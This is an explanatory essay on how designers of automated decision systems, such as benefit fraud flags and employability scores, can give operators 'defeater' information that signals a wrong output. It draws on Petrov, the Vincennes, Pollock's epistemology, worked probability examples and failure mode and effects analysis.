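# Defeater Information in Automated Decision Systems

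## Why operators cannot tell when an output is wrong

An automated decision system is software that produces a score, a flag or a recommendation that somebody then uses to make a decision about a person. Public employment services use such systems to estimate who will find work, American courts use COMPAS, and recruiters use a HireVue system that scores job interviews. The output is what the system produces for a single case, such as "possible fraud" or a risk score of 17. The operator is the person, often an official, who receives the output and decides what to do, or can at least step in. The affected person is the one the decision is about.

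All automated decision systems are sometimes wrong, and the operator usually has no good way of telling when. A defeater is information that weakens an operator's reasons for believing an output. In *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong*, the philosophers Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2022) proposed that designers build defeaters into the systems. They based their argument on epistemology, the study of knowledge, and worked through the proposal on paper for a system that the Dutch tax agency used, but did not test it with operators.

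### Petrov and the Vincennes

The argument opens with two military cases in which the operators were in much the same position as an official who receives a fraud flag from an automated system.

On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was monitoring the satellite system that watched for American missile launches. According to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, The Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017), an alarm indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear-armed missiles. The display went from "launch" to "missile strike", the highest level of certainty. Petrov had about 25 minutes before any missile could land, and after five minutes he decided that the alarm was probably false. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives his later account of the main reason, which was that an American first strike would have come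 as a barrage. He also distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing, though Buijsman and Veluwenkamp point out that it could not have shown anything in the first few minutes. Sunlight reflecting off the tops of clouds had set off the alarm. According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he breached his instructions by dismissing it, and he told the broadcaster he had understood that nobody could correct him if he was wrong.

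On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down seven minutes into its flight, killing 290 people. They had access to evidence against that identification. *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes* (Rochlin, 1990) describes how someone skimmed a list of commercial flights and missed the entry for Flight 655, and how the captain acknowledged a warning that the aircraft might be commercial, then essentially ignored it. The instruments showed the aircraft climbing steadily while a crew member kept reporting that it was descending. The crew of the USS Sides, a nearby frigate with less sophisticated equipment, tracked the same aircraft and judged it non-hostile seconds before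 the Vincennes fired.

The label "F-14" came from a person interpreting a stray signal. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Aegis, the ship's radar and weapons system, had collected accurate data but could not identify types of aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that this remained a matter for human judgement. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp instead attribute the misidentification to misleading system information. In their account, an operator forgot to reset the range of the identification system, which then picked up a military aircraft standing on the airfield. A military identification signal did appear once, and a parked aircraft is a plausible source, but nobody could confirm it. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp also say that the altitude was shown only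 on a distant screen, but the console directly in front of the captain's air-defence adviser could show it in real time, and the adviser did not look. The large displays that the captain watched could not.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp say that the missing information would have changed the outcome, but the officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed with each other. Crowe thought the correct altitude was unlikely to have changed the decision, given that an unidentified aircraft was closing on the ship, warnings had gone unanswered and there were less than five minutes to decide. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been decisive.

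The Vincennes is a poor example of software producing a wrong answer, but a very good example of contrary evidence that was available and did not change the decision. Rochlin dismissed the Navy's defence that Aegis had performed correctly, arguing that if ship, crew and computers together fail to produce the right outcome, they have failed as a system. Petrov had less evidence than the Vincennes crew. Something he happened to know about nuclear strategy, and his own distrust of his equipment, saved the situation. It would be rash to design a benefits office on the assumption that every official will have similar knowledge and distrust.

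### Epistemic dependence

Philosophers call the operator's predicament epistemic dependence. The term goes back to John Hardwig, who used it in 1985 for the way people rely on experts. Jeroen van den Hoven applied it to computers in 1998. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp quote his definition, on which a user depends epistemically on a system if she can only explain what she did and why in terms of the system, because she may have no "system independent reasons" to offer. In *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, van den Hoven raised the moral concern that computer users may lose the ability to think for themselves about the right thing to do and to account to others for what they have done.

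Rooksby (2009), in *How to be a responsible slave*, stays closer to Hardwig. On her account, someone depends on an expert when she has good reason to believe what the expert holds true but cannot assess its truth herself. Such dependence is extremely common. Rooksby depends in this way on her mechanic, on the makers of her power tools, and on physicists for the theory of relativity. She thinks van den Hoven exaggerated its consequences when he argued that people who work under time pressure with systems they cannot scrutinise are "epistemically enslaved" and so not morally responsible for the disasters that follow. An air traffic controller who can see a plane heading for a runway may disbelieve a computer that lists the runway as clear. An operator who cannot check an output may still have a choice about how to act on it. Rooksby's example is the French police officers who shot a driver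 dead because a computer record wrongly listed his car as stolen. Even if they could not have known the record was false, they could have responded without shooting him.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp define an operator as epistemically dependent on a system if and only if it is difficult for her to verify its outputs independently. They drop the requirement in these earlier accounts that checking be impossible. They also drop the requirement that the operator have good reason to trust the system, since an employer may leave people no choice but to use it.

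Operators depend more on a system when its outputs are harder to check. Dependence is greatest when an operator receives only a verdict, with no supporting evidence and no other source on the question. A recruiter with a HireVue score is in a better position because she could watch the recorded interview, but she seldom has time to, so in practice she depends on the score almost as heavily. The degree of dependence therefore varies with the operator's available time as well as with the software.

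An operator who depends on the system for information may be willing to overrule it but have no evidence that an output is wrong. This differs from automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated cue despite available evidence against it.

### Why understanding the system is not enough

Operators can understand an algorithm completely and still be unable to tell when its output is wrong. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp give the example of an algorithm that decides between A and not-A by flipping a coin. Anyone can understand this algorithm, so it is not opaque in the sense they take from Paul Humphreys, who calls a process opaque to a person at a given time when she does not know all the elements of it that matter for judging its results. But an operator who receives only the result, and must choose based on it, cannot check whether A is true.

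People can also detect a wrong output without understanding how the system produced it. For example, someone who does not know how a program factorises large numbers can still multiply the factors together and check whether they give the original number.

The coin is an extreme case, and an operator who understands it at least knows to ignore it. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp accept that an explanation of how an algorithm reached its output can expose bad grounds for it, and they count such explanations as one source of defeaters. But an explanation cannot supply a further fact about the world, such as an entry in a flight schedule. A recruiter who learns exactly how the software weighted a candidate's answers still does not know whether the candidate can do the job.

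### Overall accuracy and the single case

Operators often cannot find out how often a system is right. Knowing this would reduce their dependence somewhat, as Buijsman and Veluwenkamp allow, and might make it unnecessary to check individual outputs. But a hiring manager, for example, never sees how the people whom the software wrongly rejected would have performed, so she cannot learn from experience how often it makes that mistake.

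An official who knows a system's accuracy rate still cannot tell which of its outputs are wrong. Suppose a system screens 10,000 benefit applications, of which 100 are fraudulent, and correctly classifies 90% of the fraudulent ones and 90% of the honest ones. It is 90% accurate overall, but it flags 990 honest applications along with 90 fraudulent ones. An official who reads "90% accurate" may well think that a flagged applicant is probably a fraudster, when the chance is about one in twelve. Better statistics would correct that mistake, but she still could not tell which 90 of the 1,080 flags are right, because every flag has the same one-in-twelve chance of being right until she learns more about the case.

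Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give a good track record. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, argues that a high frequency of accurate outputs indicates a reliable algorithm. He is responding to Humphreys, who holds that egregious errors should count against an algorithm however rare they are. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that reliability is the wrong criterion, since a model can have a high proportion of correct outputs while relying on the wrong features or performing unevenly across contexts. He ties trust to whether users are in a position to know that the outputs are correct. Vandenburgh's question is more useful to an official reviewing a flagged applicant, because Durán and Humphreys disagree about how to assess the algorithm as a whole, and she could resolve their disagreement without learning whether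 this applicant is one of the errors.

### The argument from practical reasoning

So far the complaint is that dependent operators will sometimes make bad decisions. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp think that something further goes wrong, in the reasoning itself. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A dependent operator treats the system's output as a reason for acting.
2. One should treat a claim as a reason for acting only if one knows it.
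3. Nobody can know a false claim.
4. So an operator who acts on a false output violates the norm in (2), and her dependence makes the violation hard for her to spot.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp restrict the opening premise to operators who trust the system or have no alternative to it. They acknowledge that people often ignore algorithms, even when they would do better to follow them. Rooksby's air traffic controller may act on the computer's information without believing it, but the argument still applies to him. Rooksby, following the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, describes him as accepting the information, which means taking it as a premise in his reasoning, and the argument requires only acceptance.

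John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley, among others, have defended the knowledge norm of practical reasoning, the claim that one should act only on what one knows. A well-known difficulty is that someone can violate this norm without being at fault. Suppose I walk to the fridge for milk because I bought a carton yesterday, but somebody has stolen it. I violated the norm because I did not know there was milk in the fridge, yet I behaved sensibly and nobody would blame me. A recruiter who follows a wrong score under time pressure seems to be in the same position.

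Buijsman and Veluwenkamp leave this dispute open. They want to use the norm to identify what went wrong in the reasoning, which is possible whether or not anybody deserves blame. They add that the knowledge norm is not essential, since a norm of acting only on what is true also rules out acting on false outputs.

A few philosophers, however, think that justified belief is enough to satisfy the norm, which is a problem for the argument. If the developers have correctly told an operator that the system is reliable overall, she may be justified in believing its output, and she then violates no norm when the output is false. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp reply that the purpose of these systems is still to produce good decisions. A defeater would have reduced or removed her justification, and she would violate the norm if she wilfully ignored one, but not if she never received it. They think this matches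 the ordinary judgement that the recruiter deserves less blame than the crew of the Vincennes, who had the contrary evidence at hand.

The reply is reasonable but involves a large concession. On the justified-belief view, an operator who follows a wrong output has reasoned properly, so the remaining argument is only that wrong outputs lead to bad decisions, which better information might prevent. That is enough to motivate a design proposal without a theory of practical reasoning. But the norms do imply that an official who was shown a sign that a flag was wrong has a much weaker plea of ignorance than one who never had any such sign.

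Buijsman and Veluwenkamp propose that designers list the ways a system can produce wrong outputs and work out, for each, what information would alert an operator to the error. The wider system should then check for that information and show the operator anything it finds, whether that is independent evidence that the output is false or a sign that the algorithm is unreliable in this case.

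## What counts as a defeater

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp took their two sorts of defeater from the philosopher John Pollock. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock developed an idea of Roderick Chisholm's into a theory of prima facie reasons, which support a conclusion without guaranteeing it, and their defeaters. Muñoz's *Defeaters and Disqualifiers* (2018) traces the distinction between the two sorts to works of 1970 and 1974, in which Pollock called them Type I and Type II defeaters. The standard names today are rebutting and undercutting defeaters.

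Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, illustrates undercutting with an object that looks red. Its looking red is a reason, though not a conclusive one, to believe that it is red. Suppose red lamps, which can make white things look red, are shining on it. Its looking red is then no longer a good reason to believe that it is red, so the lighting is an undercutting defeater. The lighting is not a reason to believe that the object is some other colour, since red things look red under red lamps too. A rebutting defeater would be a reason to believe that the object is not red, for example if a trustworthy person who saw it in daylight says it is white.

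On the Vincennes, the flight schedule was a rebutting defeater for the label "military". A message that nobody had reset the identification system's range would have been an undercutting defeater. Petrov's knowledge of nuclear strategy gave him something like a rebutting defeater, and his distrust of the satellites gave him something like an undercutting one.

Pollock and Joseph Cruz later defined a defeater as something that leaves a person with no reason to believe a conclusion when combined with her original reason for it, as McGrath (2021) explains in *Undercutting Defeat*. McGrath also counts a mere reduction in support as defeat, and this looser definition is the useful one for automated systems. An official usually has to decide whether a claim is likely enough to be fraudulent to justify an investigation, rather than whether she believes outright that it is, so a defeater has to be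 able to change a probability by degrees.

### Rebutting and undercutting in numbers

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp use definitions that the philosopher Matthew Kotzen published in 2019. Let H be the hypothesis that the output is true, E the evidence that the system produced it, and D the possible defeater. D is a rebutting defeater (Kotzen's own word is "opposing") when two conditions hold:

p(H | E & D) < p(H | E)

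p(H | D) < p(H)

D makes the output less likely to be true for someone who has seen it, and would also have made H less likely for someone who had not.

Undercutting is about how strongly the output supports H. Write dc(E, H, K) for the degree to which E confirms H, given background knowledge K. Then D is an undercutting defeater when

dc(E, H, K) > dc(E, H, K & D)

Kotzen considers several ways of measuring this degree and prefers the log likelihood ratio:

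dc(E, H, K) = log [ p(E | H & K) / p(E | not-H & K) ]

The ratio compares how often the system produces the output when the output is true with how often the system produces it when it is false. If the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the output carries no information. A larger ratio always has a larger logarithm, so comparing the ratios is enough.

In a hypothetical benefits office, 2% of claims are irregular. The office's system flags 80% of the irregular claims and 10% of the regular ones. Out of 10,000 claims, it flags 160 of the 200 irregular ones and 980 of the 9,800 regular ones. So 160 of the 1,140 flagged claims, or 14%, are irregular. The flag's likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 10%, which is 8.

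An official now finds a record in a population register that the claimant lives at the stated address. 20% of irregular claims and 90% of regular ones have such a record. Assume that the record is independent of the flag given the truth, meaning that the system flags irregular claims equally often with and without a record, and likewise for regular claims. Among the flagged claims, 32 irregular and 882 regular ones then have a record, so the chance of irregularity falls to 32 in 914, or 3.5%. Both conditions for rebutting hold. On its own, the record would lower the chance from the original 2% to 0.45%, and the flag's likelihood ratio is still 8 because the record does not affect how often the system flags irregular or regular claims.

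Suppose instead the official finds that the claim has an unusual input, a combination of household and income that hardly occurred in the model's training cases. On such claims the system flags 50% of the irregular ones and 40% of the regular ones, so the likelihood ratio of a flag drops from 8 to 1.25. Assume also that unusual claims are no more likely to be irregular than others. Out of 10,000 unusual claims, the system would flag 100 irregular and 3,920 regular ones, so the chance that a flagged claim is irregular is about 2.5%. The unusual input undercuts the flag but does not rebut it, because someone who knew only that the claim was unusual would still put the chance of irregularity at 2%.

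| What the official knows about the claim | Chance of irregularity without the flag | Chance with the flag | Likelihood ratio of the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 2% | 14% | 8 |
| The register has a record | 0.45% | 3.5% | 8 |
| The input is unusual | 2% | 2.5% | 1.25 |

The undercutting defeater lowers the probability more than the rebutting one here, so strength is not what distinguishes them. Without the flag, only the record would lower the official's belief that the claim is irregular below 2%. If she mistook the unusual input for a rebutting defeater, she would consider the claimant cleared, when the claim is about as likely to be irregular as any other.

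If we measure confirmation by the likelihood ratio, a claimant's record does not undercut the flag, because the system works exactly as well on claimants with records as on those without. The record would count as undercutting the flag if we instead measured confirmation by how many percentage points the flag adds. The flag ordinarily adds 12 points, but for a claimant with a record it adds only 3, taking the chance from 0.45% to 3.5%.

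Real defeaters are often less pure than these. As McGrath notes, a single piece of information can count against both the conclusion and its connection with the evidence. Suppose claims sent through a municipal help desk arrive in a format the system handles badly, with the same rates of 50% and 40%, and only 1% of them are irregular. The help desk's stamp then both rebuts and undercuts, and a flagged claim with the stamp has a 1.2% chance of being irregular. Information can also undercut the flag while supporting its conclusion. If fraudsters tended to submit strange claims, so that 20% of unusual claims were irregular, the flag would be just as weak as before, but a flagged unusual claim would have a 24% chance of being irregular. A warning that the flag is unreliable would then accompany a claim that deserves more suspicion than the average flagged one. The simpler version of the example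 depends on the assumption that unusualness is unrelated to irregularity, which a designer would have to check.

Kotzen's definitions require probabilities for hypotheses, which frequentist statisticians prefer to avoid. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp offer them an alternative based on the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo's severity requirement. On her view, data warrant a hypothesis only if they agree with it and it would very probably not have passed the test so well had it been false. Regular claims go unflagged 90% of the time, but unusual regular claims only 60% of the time, so the test is less severe when the input is unusual. A register record acts as a further test, and its result disagrees with the hypothesis that the claim is irregular. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp think the framework might help where tests conflict. But severity takes no account of how common irregular claims are.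 Six in seven flagged claims are regular even though 90% of regular claims go unflagged, so an official deciding about one claimant also needs the base rate.

### Evidence the system has already used

The register record was a defeater because the system had not seen it. Suppose the developers had given the model the register as an input, and the model flags a claimant with a record only when the other signs are strong. It catches 72% of the irregular claims with a record and flags just 2% of the regular ones. That makes about 29 irregular claims among some 205 flagged claims with records, or 14%, the same proportion as for flagged claims in general. (The overall rates of 80% and 10% can stand, provided the system flags 82% of all claims without a record.)

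For someone who knows of the flag, the record no longer lowers the probability, so Kotzen's first condition fails and the record is not a defeater. It would still reassure someone who did not know of the flag. An official who went on to discount the flag to 3.5% would be counting the record twice, and if she cleared everyone with a record, she would approve all 29 irregular claims. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp recognise this danger and call the extent to which the system has already incorporated the information a crucial question. They would show officials strong evidence that is independent of the system, possibly with a further human review before anyone approves the claim. A model may also have used the record but given it too little weight. The record then retains some force, but an official cannot work out how much by looking at it.

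Muñoz describes a different way for evidence to become useless. Alice tells you that Bob said something, and you believe her. Then she shows you Bob's letter. You no longer need Alice's testimony, though the letter confirms it rather than discrediting it. Muñoz calls the letter a disqualifier. In a benefits office, a flag might only relay a match with an employer's payroll file. Once an official has read the file, the flag adds nothing, though she now has better grounds for suspicion.

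Disqualifiers are a problem for Kotzen's definition of undercutting. Given that Bob wrote the letter, Alice is equally likely to report it whether or not Bob was right, so the likelihood ratio of her report falls to 1. By the inequality above, the letter undercuts her testimony. Muñoz objects that this is not defeat, which seems correct because nobody's confidence in the conclusion has fallen. The simplest repair is to require that a defeater also lower the probability of the output, which is how Buijsman and Veluwenkamp describe defeaters before they give the formal definitions. This also excludes the case of the strange claims, 20% of which were irregular, because the suspicion grew even though the flag became weaker evidence.

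Two pieces of evidence can each make the other redundant. If Alice and Alicia, equally honest, both heard Bob, you may rely on either report but should not add them together. Muñoz thinks Kotzen recognised the redundancy in such cases but wrongly treated it as one-sided. An office with two systems that read the same database faces this problem. If they always flag the same claims, the second flag adds no evidence, and the chance of irregularity stays at 14%. An official who treats the flags as independent will multiply 8 by 8 and get 57%.

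### Warnings that do not apply to the case

Whether a piece of information defeats anything depends on what the operator already knows. In the invented system, six out of seven flags are wrong. If an official knows this, it is part of her background knowledge, K, and the 14% already reflects it. If she had thought that flags were nearly always right, learning it would lower her confidence, but in every flag equally.

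A warning about some cases can mislead an official about the others. Suppose that 5% of claims are unusual and that the office prints "unreliable for unusual inputs" beside every flag. The unusual claims produce 201 of the 1,140 flags, and only 5 of those 201 are right. Of the other 939 flags, 155 (16.5%) are right. If a claim is ordinary, the official should be slightly more confident in its flag than the average for all flags would justify, but the warning will probably make her less confident. To make the warning useful, the system has to detect which claims are unusual and attach the warning only to them.

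An official may also be wrong about what the output rests on. McGrath discusses a case, adapted from the philosopher Scott Sturgeon, of a milk taster who thinks she judges milk by taste but really judges it by smell. Somebody tells her, wrongly, that she is hallucinating a smell. Sturgeon holds that her judgement of the milk remains justified because she does not believe she based it on smell. He concludes that undercutting depends on what people believe about the sources of their beliefs. McGrath replies that Sturgeon has found a third kind of defeat, which McGrath calls higher-order, in which a person has a reason to think that her belief has an unreliable basis, whatever its actual basis is. McGrath thinks Pollock's account of undercutting holds up for inferences, such as those an official draws from a flag.

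The dispute also matters in practice. Suppose an office warns its staff of errors in this month's employer data, and an official assumes a flag came from those data when it came from an address check. Her doubt about the flag is reasonable given what she believes, but nothing is wrong with it. The office could prevent this mistake by showing the warning only on flags that used the faulty data.

### Defeaters with defeaters of their own

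If the register record turns out to belong to another person with the same name, the mistaken match undercuts the record, and the chance of irregularity goes back to 14%. More generally, in Pollock's theory, a consideration that is itself defeated outright can no longer defeat anything, and the conclusion it threatened is restored.

Two considerations may also defeat each other. Pollock imagines two equally reliable friends, Smith and Jones. Smith says it is raining outside, and Jones says it is a fine day. With no other evidence, one should believe neither. Pollock calls this collective defeat, and he argues that considerations defeated in this way can still cast doubt on further conclusions, while those defeated outright cannot. If two registers disagreed about an address, an official would be in this position about the address, but she would still have the flag and the base rate as evidence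 about the claim.

Officials can also dismiss a warning because they believe that such warnings are usually wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether an unjustified belief can be a defeater. *A Defense of Doxastic Defeaters* argues that it can, using a theory on which there are two kinds of rationality. The paper acknowledges the worry that irresponsible people could then make themselves immune to defeat by inventing defeaters for their defeaters. In *The Structure of Defeat*, Graham and Lyons reject doxastic defeaters as the philosopher Jennifer Lackey understands them, as well as her normative defeaters, which are, roughly, doubts that a person should have had but did not.

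An official has good reason to discount a warning if she has seen nine in ten earlier ones turn out to be false alarms, but not if she is merely tired of warnings. The two dismissals look the same to an observer, so an office would need to record how often its warnings are right to tell them apart.

### When a search finds no defeater

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp briefly suggest that it might be equally helpful to tell an operator that nothing is wrong. They take the idea from Klein, who in 2014 used the term "confirmers" for signs that the system is reliable in this case or that other sources lead to the same conclusion. They do not pursue the idea because they focus on outputs that are wrong.

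In the invented office, 128 irregular and 98 regular claims among the 1,140 flagged have no record in the register. An official who searches and finds nothing should raise her estimate that the claim is irregular from 14% to 57%. The same figures that make the record a good defeater produce this rise. If a piece of evidence turns up for most honest claimants and few dishonest ones, its absence has to count against the claimant.

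So a check meant to protect honest people makes things worse for the honest people who fail it. Those 98 regular claimants may have moved house recently, or a clerk may have misspelled their names, and they now look four times as suspicious as before the search. The 57% is also correct only if the search took place and worked as usual. If an interface shows defeaters and otherwise stays blank, an official cannot tell an empty result from a failed connection to the register.

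### Acting on a flag that is only undercut

Rebutting defeaters support a particular answer, which in this example is to pay the claim. An official who has only undercutting defeaters learns that the flag is weak, but not what the right answer is. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp concede that this may leave operators with no clear right answer, and that some might make worse decisions as a result.

Pollock separates what to believe from what to do. Someone with equally good reasons for two picnic sites may as well choose at random, since either is better than no picnic. A doctor whose evidence is evenly balanced between two diseases should not choose a treatment at random if the wrong one would do great harm and treating neither disease would do little harm. Both should acknowledge that they do not know, and then decide what to do based on the value of each option.

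When the flag is undercut, the official is left with a 2.5% probability that the claim is irregular. Suppose an investigation costs the office and the claimant 100 euros in time and trouble, and finding an irregular claim is worth 1,000 euros. Investigating is worthwhile when the probability is above 10%, so she should investigate an ordinary flagged claim but not the undercut one. If finding an irregular claim were worth 10,000 euros, the threshold would be 1%, and she should investigate despite the defeater. But her reason would then be almost entirely the base rate, which also applies to unusual claims that the system did not flag, 1.7% of which are irregular. It would therefore be hard to justify singling out the flagged claimants.

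A sensible rule, then, is to treat a claim with a badly undercut flag much as the office would if the system had produced nothing. But the official will rarely know that the likelihood ratio has fallen to exactly 1.25. The office has few results for unusual cases, so she knows only that the flag is weaker evidence than usual, not how much weaker. The rule also needs an ordinary procedure to fall back on, and an official who receives only a flag may not have one. Nor is doing nothing harmless, as it was for Pollock's doctor, because a claimant waiting for a decision may need the money for rent.

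### Explanations, accuracy figures and prompts to reflect

Designers also show operators other information that resembles defeaters, such as explanations. An explanation is a defeater only when it exposes bad grounds for the output, for instance by showing that changing only the claimant's nationality would remove the flag. If it shows that the system flagged a claim because the declared income differs from the employer's figure, it gives the official no reason to trust the flag less.

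The official needs the general accuracy figures, the 80% and the 10%, to judge how much a defeater should change her mind, although these figures do not show that any particular flag is wrong.

If a prompt such as "Are you sure?" appears beside every flag, it is not evidence about the claim, though it may lead the official to search the register, where she may find a defeater. Much the same is true of "reflection machines", which question people about the reasons for their decisions. But if the prompt appears only when the system has detected an unusual input, an official who knows this can infer that the flag is weaker evidence than usual. The prompt's appearance then undercuts the flag, whatever its wording.

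### A narrower account of undercutting

In a 2025 paper, Veluwenkamp and Buijsman describe undercutting defeaters as contesting the system's data inputs. Their broader 2022 definition covered any information that the system is unreliable in a specific case. Information that a claimant's income was mistyped fits both descriptions, because a flag based on the wrong figure is weak evidence about the claimant.

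Much of what the earlier definition covered has nothing to do with faulty data. In Pollock's example, the input is accurate because the object really does look red, but the lamps still undercut the conclusion that it is red. Every entry in the unusual claim may also be accurate, but the model learned from different cases, so its flag has a likelihood ratio of 1.25 instead of the 8 the official expects. The narrower description also leaves out a low confidence score from the model, and a pattern in the training data that no longer holds because fraudsters have changed their methods. An official who checked only whether the data were correct would find nothing wrong in any of these cases.

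## Deriving defeaters from the ways a system can err

Designers cannot prepare a defeater for an error they have not thought of. To list errors, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp borrow a method called failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers use to look for failures before they happen. A failure mode is a way something can fail, such as a valve sticking shut. The US military developed the procedure in the 1940s, according to the American Society for Quality's guide *FMEA*.

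### How an FMEA works

An FMEA begins with the parts of a system and works forward to what happens when one of them fails. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) contrasts this with fault tree analysis, which begins with an unwanted event, such as an explosion. The usual steps of an FMEA are these:

1. A team of people who know different sides of the process divides it into steps or components and writes down what each is for.
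2. For each of these functions, the team lists the ways it could fail. ASQ considers this the most important activity in the whole analysis.
3. The team traces the effects of each failure and looks for its causes.
4. It rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for occurrence and for detection.
5. It multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and ranks the failures by it.
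6. It chooses countermeasures, starting with the highest numbers, and then rates the failures again.

A higher detection score means that a failure is harder to notice. *Online exams and the COVID-19 pandemic*, which applied FMEA to the fairness of exams, uses 1 for a failure that somebody will almost certainly notice and 10 for one that is almost impossible to notice.

Multiplying the ratings is hard to defend because a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) give an example in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*. A failure rated 3, 8 and 8, with severity first, scores 192, and so does one rated 8, 3 and 8. Raising each severity by one point increases the first score to 256 and the second to 216. According to ReliaMag's *How to Perform FMEA*, the car industry's 2019 handbook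 replaced the product with a lookup table for this reason. The table assigns a priority to combinations of ratings (Quality Magazine).

The ratings are also subjective and slow to produce. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reviews attempts to predict them with machine learning from records of past failures. A benefits office would struggle to supply such records because it seldom finds out which uninvestigated claims were irregular. The office can still use the ratings for rough sorting.

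### Countermeasures that consist of information

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, brought FMEA into AI auditing. They knew of no earlier use of it to examine ethical risks in large-scale AI products. In their method, the company that builds the system audits it before launch, in five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. The auditors begin the FMEA during mapping and use its ranking of possible failures to decide what to test. They then try to provoke those failures and update the FMEA with the results before writing the final risk analysis.

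One of their hypothetical clients wants a tool that screens reports of child abuse. The FMEA soon shows that both kinds of error can do serious harm. False positives overwhelm staff and may separate families, while a false negative may leave a child injured or dead. The auditors might recommend stopping this project, whereas they might recommend more diverse training data to a second client, who wants photo booths that detect smiles.

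These countermeasures change the system or prevent its launch. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp use the same kind of analysis to decide what to tell the operator. They hope that causal models will eventually prevent many errors, but they expect errors to continue in the meantime. On the FMEA scales, a defeater improves an error's detection rating without changing its severity or occurrence. For an epistemically dependent operator, nearly every error has a detection rating close to 10.

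An available defeater may still be useless in practice. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp point out that the crew of the Vincennes had to read the flight schedule in a dark room while the ship made sharp turns.

### The five error modes

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp list five error modes: general inaccuracy, covariate shift, missing features, bias and spurious correlation. They regard most of these as forms of overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training data that do not hold elsewhere. They treat the modes separately because detecting each one requires different information.

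General inaccuracy is error without a specific fault behind it. A model that classifies 90% of its test cases correctly will also misclassify some ordinary cases in use. For example, an employment service's model might give two forklift drivers with identical records the same low score for their chance of finding work, although a former colleague is about to hire one of them. An uncertainty estimate can undercut the score when the data don't settle the answer. An explanation can also undercut a result by showing that it rests on bad grounds, as when a program labels a video "cat" mainly because of pixels that show grass. A rebutting defeater has to come from another source, such as a separate program that detects barking in the video or a job offer for the forklift driver.

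Covariate shift occurs when the cases a model is applied to differ from its training cases, because the developers sampled badly or because the world has changed. If the employment service trained its score on people who had lost jobs in shops and offices, the score will be less reliable for the steelworkers who register after a steelworks closes. A warning that a steelworker's data look unlike the training data would undercut that person's score.

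In Buijsman and Veluwenkamp's own example, a service introduces a programme for jobseekers with certain skills, and nobody updates the model. A jobseeker who is eligible now has better prospects than her score suggests, so her eligibility rebuts a low score. The relationship between her skills and her prospects has changed, which statisticians call concept drift. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp put this under the same heading as covariate shift, but a search for unusual inputs could miss her because she may look exactly like people in the training data. To catch the error, the service needs somebody who notices that a policy has changed and knows which scores it affects.

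A model can also lack a relevant feature. Some American systems estimated employability from occupation, education, employment history and county. If "education" covers only school degrees, a jobseeker who has learned to program will do better than such a score predicts. Another who looks after a sick parent may do worse, because she can work fewer hours. Neither fact is in the data, and Buijsman and Veluwenkamp doubt that officials would notice the gap on their own. They suggest that affected people should be able to supply such facts themselves, as rebutting defeaters. That will work better for the programmer than for the carer. If the carer fears losing her benefit for seeming unavailable for work, she has a good reason not to mention her parent, and the office will continue to overestimate her employability.

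Bias can enter when the training data contain few women, or when the employers in those data hired fewer women. If a public employer's software recommends a man for a post and rejects a woman with the same qualifications, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp count the man's recommendation as a rebutting defeater for her rejection. They would also test whether changing only a protected characteristic, such as gender or nationality, changes the output.

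Spurious correlations are patterns in the data that reflect no real dependence. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp give the example of a system that Wu and Zhang developed in 2016 to predict criminality from photographs of faces, and they raise the same problem for software that infers emotions from facial expressions. A benefits office would make a similar mistake if it used facial expressions in video interviews to judge whether claimants were honest.

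### Two doubtful members of the list

Whether bias counts as a defeater is contested, because a biased output can still be true. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp acknowledge that the objection to bias is moral, whereas a defeater has to make the output less likely to be true. They reply that biased systems are plausibly less accurate in general, because gender and nationality do not typically affect whether someone commits fraud or is employable, even where the data show a correlation.

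This reply is more convincing for fraud than for employability. If employers discriminate against foreign applicants, a foreign jobseeker will take longer to find work, and a score that reflects this may be correct. An official who learns that nationality lowered the score has a strong reason, and perhaps a legal duty, not to hold it against the jobseeker. But she still has no reason to expect the jobseeker to find work sooner than the score predicts.

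The label "rebutting" is doubtful too. Suppose an official learns that a fraud flag would disappear if the claimant had a different nationality. A rebutting defeater would lower the probability of fraud even for someone who had never seen the flag, but nationality's role in the score does not do that. If nationality has no bearing on fraud, its role in the score undercuts the flag as evidence of fraud, which is still a good reason to tell the official about it.

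Spurious correlation raises a different difficulty. The evidence that faces do not reveal criminality applies equally to every output of a system that relies on faces. An official who received that evidence beside each score should ignore every score, as she would if she knew the algorithm flipped a coin, and her office would then have no use for the system. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp see no readily available tool for detecting the problem, and advise designers to consult the scientific literature before they build anything. The right countermeasure here is to cancel the project, an option that Raji and colleagues consider for the abuse screening tool.

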